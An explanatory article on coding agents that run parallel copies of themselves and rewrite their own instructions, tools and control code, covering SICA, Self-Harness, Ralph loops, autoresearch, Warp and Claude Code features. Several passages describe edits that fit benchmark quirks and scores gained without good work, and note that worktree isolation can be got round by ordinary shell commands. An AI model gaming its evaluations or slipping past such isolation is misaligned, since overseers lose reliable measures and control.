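# Coding agents that run parallel copies of themselves and rewrite their own instructions

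## The parts of a coding agent, and what it means for one to change itself

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write, run and repair software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A person gives the agent a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the code, edits files, runs tests and tries again when they fail. Its behavior depends partly on files that contain written instructions, notes from earlier work and small programs it uses as tools. The agent can edit these files too. In a self-modifying loop, the agent repeatedly attempts tasks, often in several parallel copies, has the results scored, and rewrites its own files before the next run. The language model itself usually doesn't change.

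### The model and what surrounds it

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set during training. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and the model keeps no memory from one request to the next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the model a "stateless inference engine". The model can take account of which project it is working on only if that information is in the text it receives.

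That text has a maximum length, the context window. The task, the standing instructions, every file the agent has opened and the output of every command all count toward it. On a long job the logs alone can exceed the window, so *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) recommends keeping such records in files, where the agent can look up what it needs. A bigger window helps only partly, because models typically attend to only part of their context, according to *Fragments* (2026), notes from a retreat on the future of software development. One developer at the retreat therefore keeps the agents.md file, which holds an agent's standing instructions, under 200 lines.

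A model on its own can only produce text. To let it act, the surrounding program gives it a list of tools and a format for requesting them. When the model writes a request in that format, for instance to run the project's tests, the program carries it out, adds the output to the text and sends it all back to the model. Programmers call this a tool call. An agent, in this sense, is a model that calls tools in a loop until it gives a final answer.

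Most of the tools are ordinary. Weng's list for coding agents includes finding and reading files, replacing an exact string in a file, running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), searching the web and starting other agents. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began their self-modification experiments with an agent that had only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files.

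The harness is everything around the model that shapes what it sees and does: instructions, tools, memory and the control code that runs the loop. Some papers call it the "scaffold". The configuration is the part of the harness that is stored in files, persists between runs and can be edited by the agent. How much of the harness it covers varies by system. In an everyday setup, it may be one instruction file. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) let the agent edit the agent system's code. Zhang and colleagues also let the agent edit its whole code repository, but not the outer program that chose which versions to develop further.

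People first improved harnesses by hand. *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) describes how, whenever an agent makes a mistake, its user changes the harness so that the same mistake cannot happen again. In a self-modifying loop, an agent makes these changes instead.

### A notation for what changes

Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair:

A = (θ, Σ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and Σ (sigma) for the harness. Σ consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic (such as routing, scheduling and safety constraints). X stands for the temporary state of a single session, such as a half-finished plan or the model's short-term working memory. X is not part of the pair (θ, Σ) because it normally disappears when the task ends.

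For agents that change over time, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, write the update as

A(t+1) = IMPROVE(A(0..t); S(t))

The letter t counts generations, so A(t) is the current agent and A(t+1) its successor. A(0..t) means every version from the original up to the current one, so the procedure can build on an older version. S(t) is the evidence that the update uses. It may contain task results, records of what the agent did, critiques, the outcome of checks, or the modifications themselves. IMPROVE is the whole procedure that turns old versions and evidence into a new version. Despite the procedure's name, the formula allows A(t+1) to be worse than A(t).

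When the weights stay fixed, A(t) = (θ, Σ(t)). The weights θ are the same in every generation t, so any difference between one agent and the next lies in Σ.

Suppose an agent keeps running a project's full test suite, which takes forty minutes and always hits a time limit. S(t) contains the logs of those failures. IMPROVE might add one line to the instruction file, naming a faster command that runs only the relevant tests, so that Σ(t+1) is Σ(t) plus that line.

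### Four things that go by the name of self-improvement

The slow test suite also helps to separate four things that people easily confuse.

If the agent sees the time-out and tries the faster command within the same session, it has merely retried. Only X has changed, so tomorrow's session will start with the slow command again.

If the agent writes the faster command into its instruction file, every later session starts with that command in its instructions. This is a lasting change to the agent's configuration, and the self-modifying loops discussed here consist of such changes. The difference from a retry can be a single saved line, since a sentence in the conversation is only temporary state until the agent saves it to the file, where it becomes configuration.

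A developer could instead retrain the model on records of successful runs, which would change its weights, θ. Ren and colleagues' survey describes updating the weights as slower and says it takes a lot of computation, but has stable effects across the model's behaviour. Changes to the harness are typically faster, easier to reverse and more dependent on context.

Finally, an AI company can use agents to help build its next model, by having them write training code or run experiments. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a short essay on agent harnesses, lists this separately from agents that edit their own tools and instructions. The agents that do this work may keep the same weights and harness, even though the company ends up with a new model.

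The phrase "recursive self-improvement" often covers several of these at once. Weng uses it broadly, for a model that rewrites its own weights, improves its training pipeline, or improves the system it is deployed in. In the near term, Weng expects the process to start with the harness and thinks a model is unlikely to start by rewriting its weights directly. Weng also thinks that models may eventually absorb many harness improvements, much as better training made many manual prompt tricks less important. If so, some gains from changing a configuration will last only until the next model arrives.

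### Three benchmarks

Researchers usually test whether a changed agent is better by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic grading. Most of the scores in this field come from three benchmarks.

SWE-bench gives the agent a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it stood before the fix. Hidden tests then check that the agent has fixed the issue without breaking anything else, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Many papers use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers reviewed. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

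Polyglot consists of 225 programming exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Aider (2024), the coding-assistant project behind the benchmark, had seven models attempt 697 exercises and kept those that three or fewer of them solved. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes the usual rules, under which a model that fails can see the test results and try once more. Zhang and colleagues did not allow this second attempt, so their scores are not directly comparable with the public leaderboard.

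Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that an agent carries out from a command line, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. Each task comes with an isolated computing environment, a test suite and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). In the version that *Occamy-1.0* (2026) uses, a task counts as solved only if the full hidden test suite passes.

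### From proof to testing

The idea of a machine that improves itself is much older than language models. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that would surpass people in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", but his argument did not include an algorithm.

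EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed in the early 1980s, was an early program that rewrote part of itself. It stored its problem-solving rules as pieces of code that it could change and test. Ren and colleagues' survey repeats computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that much of EURISKO's success depended on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. The program could generate changes to itself but was far less able to tell which were good.

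Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a strict answer to that problem. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite helps. It has two parts to begin with. One acts in the world, and the other searches systematically for pairs, each made up of a candidate rewrite and a proof that the rewrite is useful. "Useful" has an exact meaning, which the machine's designer supplies as a utility function. A typical one is

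u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

where s is the machine's internal state, Env the state of its environment, r the reward at each time step and T the end of the machine's life. E means the expected value, so u is the total reward the machine can expect from now on. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved that

u(rewrite now) > u(leave the code alone and keep searching)

The rule is strong because the right-hand side of the inequality is the value of continuing to search, which leaves open every rewrite the machine might find later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that the present rewrite is worth more than waiting for any of them. Schmidhuber concludes that such a rewrite is globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. The same rule applies to the utility function, which the machine may replace only if the new one is provably better by the standard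 of the old one.

The machine needs axioms that formally state how its hardware works, what its initial program is, what resources each action uses, what earns reward and how the environment may respond. It also has to ignore any change that it cannot prove is an improvement. Some improvements cannot be proved even in principle because, as Gödel showed, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Others would take more time or memory to prove than the machine has. Schmidhuber points out that some proofs may still be easy, for instance that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief effort of making the change.

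Few changes to a language-model agent resemble that example. We can describe the arithmetic inside a model exactly, including its weights, but no one knows how to get from billions of multiplications to a proof that "this extra sentence in the instructions will make the agent fix more bugs". Such a proof would also need axioms about the tasks that users will bring and a formula for what makes a repair good. Zhang and colleagues consider proof impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions, and give the example of extra tools. Even a tool for running tests may not help a coding agent, because its effect depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

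So they replaced proof with testing. In their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent changes its code and a coding benchmark then measures the result. This makes self-modification feasible with today's models, but a test score supports a much weaker conclusion than a proof. Schmidhuber's inequality covers the machine's whole remaining life, including later rewrites, while a score covers only how the agent did on the test's tasks on one occasion. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely on what they call a key assumption, that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding and that better coding makes the agent better at modifying itself.

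A self-modifying agent depends heavily on its tests, and even well-maintained tests have faults. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious defects in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. The defect rate across all 500 tasks is probably lower, because the audit selected tasks that o3 struggled with. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, which is evidence that the models had seen those tasks in training. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

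A self-modifying loop demands more of a test than a single evaluation does, because it uses the test repeatedly and bases further changes on the results. Ren and colleagues call this common pattern "evaluate-and-select", and warn that repeated optimisation against a fixed set of tasks may produce agents adapted to that set. Their own method leaves task scores out of S(t). The model reads the code of several candidate changes and combines those that seem compatible, and automatic checks establish only that the resulting program is valid and runs. When they measured one such run afterwards, the score had risen from 60.0% to 86.7% over five accepted updates, but it had also fallen twice along the way, which the loop could not detect without task scores.

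## How the loop runs in everyday coding setups

Developers also run self-modifying loops on ordinary projects, with a commercial coding agent and no benchmark. *A Technique for Self-Improving Agents* (dataviz1000, 2026) describes one such loop, built on Claude Code. The project, intercept, turns websites into typed JSON APIs. For each site, the agent writes a program that returns the site's data in a fixed format that other software can read.

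The developer found that a correction for one website would break the agent's work on another. In intercept, an agent called the orchestrator therefore starts several copies of itself, each running separately in its own workspace. All the copies get the same instructions, stored in a folder named `.claude`, but each works on a different website. They don't have access to the orchestrator's conversation, so their only information about earlier failures comes from the instructions.

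The workspaces are Git worktrees. Git is a program that records versions of a project, called commits. A worktree is an additional working directory for the same Git repository, normally on its own branch (a separate line of commits). Two copies of the agent can change the same file in separate worktrees without overwriting each other's work.

When the copies finish, the orchestrator checks how each one did. If the results got worse, it reverts its last edit. Otherwise it changes the instructions to fix a remaining failure, or to reach the same result with fewer tool calls and less text. Then it starts new copies with the revised instructions. The orchestrator uses the same `.claude` folder as the copies, so each edit also changes its own instructions.

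A round takes about 20 minutes, and the developer reports having to give a lot of input in each. The agent tended to fill its instructions with examples from particular sites, and the developer had to make it state the general problem instead. Later rounds became "more and more unsupervised".

The post is a personal report, with no scores and no comparison with instructions that a person wrote. The developer stepped in less often, but this is weak evidence of improvement because people also step in less as they come to trust a tool. Running the same instructions on several sites does guard against edits that help one of them and break another. To find out whether the instructions work on other sites, the developer would need to test them on held-out tasks, meaning tasks never used to choose between versions.

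### One agent, or an orchestrator with workers

The same developer distinguishes two patterns in an agent-tuning project. In "recursion", a single agent attempts a task, reflects on the result, reads its own instruction file, edits it and restarts. In "orchestration", one agent prepares separate workspaces, sends a worker into each, grades the workers against a scorecard and edits their instructions.

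Both patterns have an improver, which changes the instructions, and a task agent, whose work is used to judge them. In recursion, one agent plays both roles. The restart is important because an agent that tries again in the same session still has its failure in context. It might succeed because of what it remembers, and the success would be wrongly attributed to the new instruction.

Alderson, a software developer, uses a simple form of recursion in which a person reviews the agent's changes to its instructions. Claude Code and Codex both save session logs. Alderson asks the agent to compare a project's logs with CLAUDE.md (Claude Code's standing instruction file) and suggest improvements, looking for moments when the user became frustrated or made the same request in several sessions. Alderson then picks the good suggestions, which turns a tedious chore into "a 30 second job". The evidence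 is easy to collect because it comes from real work, but the routine doesn't include rerunning old tasks to see whether the new instructions help.

The same idea can extend to the agent's code. In *Self-Forking Agents*, Eidhof set out to build an agent that would fork itself (start a copy) and improve its own code when told to over the messaging app Telegram.

The developer of intercept wrote detailed orchestration instructions in another project, and the online directory SkillsMP lists them as a skill called *instruction-tuning*. A skill is a folder of written instructions for one kind of job, which the agent can look up when that job comes up. Here the job is to test ideas about financial markets, so each worker gets a hypothesis, such as that a certain signal predicts a price, and writes an experiment to test it. The experiments serve only to test the instructions: "The agent output is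 throwaway. The instruction improvements are the product."

A cycle runs as follows:

1. The orchestrator deletes the previous experiment, checks its instructions for contradictions and repetition, and commits them. Each worker starts from the latest commit, so an edit left out of that commit doesn't reach the worker.
2. It starts a worker in a new worktree. The worker may make up to 200 tool calls, and the orchestrator checks on it about every three minutes.
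3. When the worker finishes, the orchestrator spends around five minutes looking for bugs. If it finds one, it skips the full review, which saves about 160,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).
4. If it finds none, it has the worker search for better settings for the experiment. It then starts a reviewer, which works through a scorecard, and an adversary, which tries to break the experiment.
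5. For each bug, the orchestrator asks what general instruction would have prevented it, and edits the files in `.claude` accordingly.
6. It deletes the experiment, commits the new instructions and starts a fresh worker.

The reviewer can award 28 points: 14 for how the experiment handles time, 8 for its accounting and 6 for how completely the worker verified the result. The orchestrator can award 7 more for following the process. The loop stops after five cycles, or earlier if fresh workers score at least 24 of the reviewer's 28 points with no help beyond the instruction files. A worker can sometimes score well without doing good work, so a score of 24 means only that the reviewer found few of the faults on its list.

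Long instructions can also contain errors that no one notices. The scorecard gives a point for reading the reference experiments before coding, but the launch step puts the worker where it can't see the folder that holds them. This seems to be the kind of contradiction that the skill instructs the orchestrator to remove.

In agent-tuning, an edit must not name a particular site, library or error. The market-testing skill includes a similar check of whether an edit states a principle or a recipe and whether an agent could apply it to a new case. These restrictions suit instructions that must work on many tasks, and they keep the file from filling with special cases. The skill sets a 50-kilobyte target for the rules because every agent loads them on every turn. For a single project, a ban on specific names can keep out useful facts, such as "this project's database library fails when two tests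 run at once".

### One edit through several rounds

In this invented example, an orchestrator starts three copies with the same instructions. One writes a program to collect data from an online shop, another from a job board and the third from a railway timetable. The program for the shop returns only 20 of its 340 products. The site loads more products only when a visitor scrolls down, and the copy never scrolled. The other two programs seem to work.

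The orchestrator reads the shop copy's log and drafts an instruction: "On the shop's product page, request pages 2 to 17 as well." This would work for the shop for now, but it would be useless on any other site and would miss the eighteenth page once the shop added one, so the developer rejects it. The orchestrator then drafts a second version: "The first response may contain only part of the data. Before you finish, check whether there is more and work out how to request it." It commits this version and starts three fresh copies.

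In the next round, the shop program returns all 340 products, and the job-board program returns 600 jobs, up from 50. The orchestrator had given the earlier job-board program a full score because nothing in its results showed that 550 jobs were missing. The copy working on the timetable, however, requests the trains for one day after another until it runs out of tool calls.

Reverting the edit would undo the gains on the other two sites, so the orchestrator keeps it and adds: "Two requests are enough to learn the pattern. Do not download everything." It then has to run all three sites again, because the new instruction might make a copy stop too early on the shop. In this third round, all three programs work.

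### Autoresearch, Ralph and Warp

Other well-known loops also repeat a cycle of running, checking and changing, but differ in what the agent may edit. In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), an agent experiments overnight with the code that trains a small language model. A Ralph loop repeatedly restarts an agent with the same prompt, and Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* is a plugin version for Claude Code. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) explains how Warp, which makes a terminal program for developers, has one agent edit another agent's instructions based on human feedback.

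| Loop | Who edits what | Who or what scores | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| intercept | The orchestrator edits the shared instructions, and the developer corrects it | The orchestrator | No stated limit |
| Market-testing skill | The orchestrator edits instructions, examples and shared code | The orchestrator, a reviewer and an adversary | 24 of 28 points, or five cycles |
| autoresearch | The agent edits the training code; a person edits the instructions | A fixed evaluation program | A person interrupts it |
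| Ralph | The agent edits the project; a person may edit the prompt | Tests, where the project has them, and the agent | An agreed phrase, an iteration limit or cancellation |
| Warp | An improver agent proposes edits to a skill; a person merges them | People who comment on the agent's work | Nothing; it runs on a schedule |

Three files matter in autoresearch. `prepare.py` holds the data preparation and the evaluation, and nobody changes it. The agent edits `train.py`, which contains the model and the training procedure, and the person edits `program.md`, which contains the agent's instructions. Every experiment trains a model for five minutes, which allows about 12 an hour and about 100 in a night. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text kept out of its training. Lower is better, and the model's vocabulary size doesn't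 affect the comparison.

According to a set of notes titled *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent commits a change if it improves the score and resets the code if it makes the score worse. If an experiment crashes, the agent tries a few times to fix it and then gives up. Verdent, a company that publishes a guide to the project, notes that under `program.md`, a tiny gain isn't worth keeping if it makes the code ugly and complex, while deleting code without losing performance is always an improvement. The file also includes an instruction, in capitals, never to stop.

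In autoresearch as published, the agent improves a training program, but its own instructions change only if a person rewrites them, so it isn't a self-modifying loop in the sense used here. Karpathy points out that one could also keep revising the instructions, stored in `program.md`, to find those that produce the fastest research progress. An agent could do this too, but its edits would take much longer to score than changes to `train.py`, which need only one five-minute run. The agent would have to run a series of experiments under the new instructions and compare the results with those from a series under the old ones.

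The Ralph loop is one line of shell code that feeds a prompt file to a coding agent, waits for the agent to finish and starts again. Each new run starts with the files that earlier runs left behind. The developer Geoffrey Huntley described the loop in July 2025 and named it after a character in *The Simpsons* who keeps going despite every setback. Anthropic's plugin uses a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs at a set moment. The hook intercepts the end of the session and feeds in the same prompt again, while the changed files and Git history remain.

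A plain Ralph loop reruns the same prompt on a project that changes between runs, so it is closer to a long series of retries than to self-modification. In *Ralph Wiggum as a Software Engineer* (2026), a summary of Huntley's method, a person refines the prompt by looking for patterns in the failures. The loop becomes self-modifying if the agent also saves lessons for later runs. A developer in the online discussion *Ask HN* describes such a setup, in which each worker hands over to the next when its context is full and a memory tool stores what it has learned.

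The plugin stops when the agent prints an agreed phrase such as "DONE", so the agent decides when the work is finished. The user can also set a maximum number of iterations. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a different arrangement, the `/goal` command in Claude Code. The user states a condition, for example a score of 90 or above on a web page quality test, with at most five tries. Whenever the agent tries to stop, an evaluator model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if the condition isn't met.

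Warp's engineers complained that an internal code-review agent's comments were unhelpful. The team rewrote the prompt by hand, which made the output more usable but took too much work to keep up. It then split the job between two skills. A base skill contains the instructions for reviewing code. An improver skill runs on a schedule, collects people's reactions to the reviews and proposes a small edit to the base skill. Warp now uses the same arrangement for agents that write specifications and agents that sort incoming bug reports and feature requests.

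Segner describes one real edit to the sorting agent. The agent had handled an issue well but left off the label "ready to spec", which tells contributors that they can start writing a specification. A maintainer commented on the issue, naming the missing label and explaining why it applied. On its next scheduled run, the improver used a Python script to collect recent issues with feedback, found the comment and wrote the smallest edit that covered it. The new instruction was to apply the label whenever an issue described a real problem, even if nobody had decided how the user interface should look. The improver submitted the edit as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect, and explained the feedback behind it. Once a person had approved and merged the edit, the agent would use it on its next run.

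Here people provide the score, which suits work that has no test, but the loop can use only the feedback they write down. Warp's founder, Zach Lloyd, therefore recommends collecting comments where people already work, and he prefers a detailed explanation from an expert to many thumbs up or down. The team also assumes that some feedback will be wrong, so it advises others to limit whose comments count or have a person review the final edit. Segner's article, a customer story on Anthropic's website, reports thousands of code reviews but no measurement of how much the agents improved.

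In *Closing the Loop*, Sechdeva describes a related system at Salesforce, a business-software company, that also drew on review comments. After six cycles, it "ran out of things to fix". The instructions may have become good by then, but this kind of loop also runs out of fixes to make when its reviewers stop noticing or reporting problems.

### What Claude Code and Codex provide

Until recently, developers had to write and maintain their own scripts to run such a loop. Osmani (2026) found in *Loop Engineering* that by June 2026 Claude Code and Codex both included the main parts: scheduled runs, worktrees, skills, connections to other tools and subagents. A subagent is a helper that the main agent starts for a particular job, with its own instructions and context window. The details change often, and those for Claude Code come from Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026 unless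 another date is given.

Claude Code's `/loop` command runs a prompt repeatedly while a session stays open. The user can set the interval or let the agent choose a delay of one minute to one hour after each run. The user can also keep default instructions in a file, `loop.md`, which the command uses when it is given no prompt. Anthropic notes that edits to this file take effect at the next run, so an agent with permission to edit it could change its own instructions between runs. Loops expire after seven days to limit how long a forgotten one can run.

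In Codex, as Osmani describes it, the user creates an "automation" by choosing a project, a prompt and a schedule. It can run in the user's working directory or in a background worktree. Runs that find something send their results to an inbox, and Codex archives the others. Osmani's example is a morning run that reads the previous day's test failures, recent commits and open issues. For each problem worth fixing, one subagent drafts a repair in its own worktree and another reviews it. A file records what the loop has tried and what remains open, so the next morning's run can continue from there.

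Codex and Claude Code both store custom subagent definitions in files, which an improver can edit. Codex keeps them in `.codex/agents/` and, as of June, started subagents only when the user asked for them. Claude Code keeps them in `.claude/agents/`. According to Anthropic, Claude Code detects an edited definition within a few seconds and uses it the next time it starts that subagent. The main conversation receives only a summary of the subagent's work. To find out why a worker failed, an orchestrator may therefore need to inspect the worker's files or have it keep a log.

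Codex has built-in worktrees, so a user can run several conversations on one repository. In Claude Code, a user can start a session in a new worktree with `--worktree`, or add the line `isolation: worktree` to a subagent's definition so that the subagent always gets its own. A common use is to try several solutions to one problem. *Loop engineering* gives an example in which the user asks for three fixes for a bug, made in parallel worktrees, and a judge to review them critically. This helps fix the bug but doesn't change the agent's instructions.

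A loop that tests edited instructions has to make sure its copies receive them. According to Anthropic, a new worktree starts by default from the main branch on the remote server, so it lacks any commit that exists only on the developer's machine. The `worktree.baseRef` setting makes it start from the current local commit instead. Even then, a subagent in its own worktree takes its starting instruction files from the main conversation, not the worktree.

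This second rule can spoil an experiment. A developer who wants to compare four variants, or copies configured differently from their parent, might put a different CLAUDE.md in each of four worktrees in the default location and start a subagent in each. All four subagents would begin with the main conversation's instructions. Their results may still differ, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the developer could easily credit one of the files for a difference it didn't cause. Starting a separate Claude Code session inside each worktree avoids this, because each session reads the CLAUDE.md there. The problem is smaller in a loop like intercept, where all copies are meant to have the same instructions, but the orchestrator still needs to check that they have the latest version.

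A new worktree also lacks files that Git doesn't track, such as a local file of passwords, unless the developer lists them in a file named `.worktreeinclude`. Installed software may be missing too. If a copy fails for either reason, an improver that sees only the poor result may rewrite instructions that were fine.

Worktrees only partly isolate copies from the rest of the project. Claude Code blocks direct file edits and Git commands that target the main working directory, but these checks don't stop an ordinary shell command from copying a file there. Copies also share some permissions. If a user approves a command in one worktree and chooses not to be asked again, the approval normally applies in the repository's other worktrees.

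Running more copies also costs more, because each subagent uses its own tokens, and it creates more work for the person in charge. Osmani observes that the number of agents a person can usefully run depends on how much of the agents' work that person can review.

Claude Code can also save lessons automatically. A subagent with its memory setting switched on gets a folder that lasts between conversations and instructions to read and update it. At the start of each run, Claude Code loads the beginning of a file named `MEMORY.md`, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. Segner distinguishes this sort of memory, which an agent keeps rewriting as it works, from skills, which people change deliberately. Both are part of the configuration. At Warp, a person must approve an edit to a skill, but in Claude Code a note in `MEMORY.md` can influence the subagent's next run without anyone having tested whether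 it helps.

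## What the agent rewrites, and whether its own edits help

Adding a note to a memory file and changing the program that runs the agent both edit the configuration, but changing the program can affect far more. *HarnessCompass* (2026), a study of automatic harness improvement, divides the editable parts into guidance and structure. Guidance is text the model reads, such as instructions, skills and memory. Structure is mostly code, such as tools and the middleware that steps in between the model and those tools. The model may overlook guidance, but middleware runs whenever its conditions hold.

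### From one line to the whole program

The smallest edit is a line of instruction. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models revise their own harnesses. (This is a different group from the one that built the Darwin Gödel Machine.) MiniMax M2.5 had been ending some tasks without producing the required file, so it added an instruction to create a first version as early as possible. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B added a limit of three exploring or executing steps in a row without changing the code or reaching a firm conclusion. Lines like these apply to every task, so in a large, unfamiliar project, the step limit could push the agent to start editing before it has found the bug.

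A skill can prescribe a whole procedure. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 left out a filter for events marked FINISH and scored 0.67. The same agent scored 1.0 with a skill that a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had written from records of earlier runs. But a skill helps only if the agent opens it, and a mistaken one can lead the agent to do the whole job wrong.

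Tools change what the agent can do. SICA, the self-improving coding agent that Robeyns and colleagues built, could at first edit a file only by overwriting all of it. It wrote a tool that edits just part of a file, and later one that finds where a Python program defines a given name. The second tool would be of little use in a C++ project, and Robeyns and colleagues note that it may have exploited a quirk of their benchmarks, which consisted mostly of Python code.

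The control code runs the loop. *BOXBOX* (2026), a study of agents that work for long periods on making software faster, gives two examples of edits to this code. One edit made it recover the session when the shell exited, instead of raising an error. Another made it condense the context after a certain number of messages, which saves space but can discard a detail the agent needs later. In Self-Harness, Qwen3.5 wrote middleware that tells the agent a file is missing and must be created at once. The condition is named `_has_tool_error`, so the message seems to appear after any tool error, even when no file is missing.

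An agent's edits have the widest effect when they change how it makes edits. In SICA, the same program does the tasks and writes the next version, so the new file-editing tool was used for both. This also means that a faulty edit can spoil later ones, including attempts to fix it. To reduce this risk, SICA has the best-scoring version so far write the next one, even if it isn't the newest.

### SICA, an early agent that edited its own code

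Before SICA appeared in April 2025, systems typically used one fixed agent to improve another. SICA used the same agent for both roles. It started with basic tools, several subagents and an overseer, a model that checked about every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck or had strayed from its task. In each round, the newest version attempted a set of benchmark tasks. The best version so far then looked through the archive of earlier versions and their results, chose an improvement and implemented it.

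"Best" depended on success, money and time:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))

An attempt that ran out of time lost half its value. A correct solution that cost $2 and took two minutes would get 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. An agent that gave up immediately and spent nothing would get 0.5, about as much as one that solved the task but used nearly all the money and time allowed.

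On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% after fourteen edits, then slipped to 51% after the fifteenth and last. Along the way, it dropped to 14% after the first edit and later fell from 44% to 27% just before reaching 53%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, its score rose only from 65% to 71%. The run mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost about $7,000.

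SICA showed that an agent could rewrite its own code for many rounds and end up with a much higher score. That score came from 50 tasks that were also used to help choose which version would write the next one, so it is less clear how much the agent improved at new tasks.

A second run, on mathematics and science questions, brought little improvement. The reasoning model inside SICA, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, while the full agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the agent's crude additions, meant to encourage reasoning, interrupted a model that had already learned to reason. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) argues more generally that an addition can become less useful, or even harmful, with a stronger model.

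Some later systems check rewrites more strictly. For example, AIDE² keeps a change it makes to itself only after a hidden evaluation, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

### Self-Harness and its test for every edit

Self-Harness (June 2026) used each model as both task agent and improver. The model started with a deliberately minimal harness, consisting of a short prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands. It could edit only the file that defines the harness, not its weights or the grader. Zhang and colleagues split the tasks into two groups and showed the improver evidence from only the first.

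Each round begins with the system running the agent on the first group to find weaknesses. It gives each failure three labels: what the grader rejected, how the agent's behavior contributed, and what general habit lay behind it. It clusters failures only if all three labels match. Suppose two runs time out, one because the agent waited for a huge download and the other because it kept repeating a broken command. An improver given only "timed out" might try the same fix for both, but the other labels separate them.

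The model then receives the main failure patterns, examples of behavior worth preserving, and summaries of earlier edits. It proposes several different edits. Each targets one pattern, changes as little as possible, and comes with a note on its expected effect and what it might make worse. The model can leave a pattern alone if the cause seems to be a hard task or the model's own limits.

Finally, the system runs each edited harness on both groups and compares it with the current one. If Δ₁ is the change in the number of passes on the first group and Δ₂ the change on the second, it accepts the edit only if

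Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and max(Δ₁, Δ₂) > 0

So an edit fails if it gains ten passes in one group but loses one in the other. This is regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work.

If several compatible edits pass, the system merges them. The published algorithm adopts the merged harness without testing it separately. The next round runs it, but only as the baseline for new edits. The system could therefore adopt two instructions that each help on their own but conflict when combined.

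Zhang and colleagues used 64 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, leaving out those that needed images or unreliable websites. They also used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 180 from AppWorld, where an agent operates apps such as a payment service for a user. Each model attempted every task twice. The pass rates on the second group changed as follows (in percent):

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
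|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

Zhang and colleagues call the second group "held-out". The improver isn't given the runs on these tasks, but the scores on them help decide which edits are kept, so they aren't held-out tasks in the sense used here. Since the rule rejects any edit that lowers either score, nine gains out of nine are less impressive than they would be on fresh tasks.

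Some of the results also rest on few attempts. The Terminal-Bench percentages are based on 42 attempts, of which MiniMax passed 17 at first and 26 at the end. GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench Verified is one more pass in 66 attempts. On Terminal-Bench, MiniMax gained 21 points on the second group but only 7 on the first, even though failures in the first group had prompted the edits. Chance probably explains part of that difference.

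The largest gain, GLM-5's on AppWorld, is too large to attribute to chance, and it came from two kinds of edit. One made the agent fetch every page of records before changing anything. In a payment task, the original agent looked only at the first page, while the revised one found and changed all 12 records. The other told the agent to distinguish requests for information from requests for an action, because AppWorld requires an empty answer after an action. Fetching all the records is useful in real work, but the empty answer is mostly a convention of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accepted edits may reflect failures specific to a benchmark.

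### Files and skills written in advance

Many coding agents have a command that makes them look through a repository and write an instruction file for it, such as AGENTS.md, before they have attempted any tasks there.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help. The study ran four models in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had written their own files. Each agent worked both without a file and with one written by a model. On the new tasks, each also worked with the developers' file.

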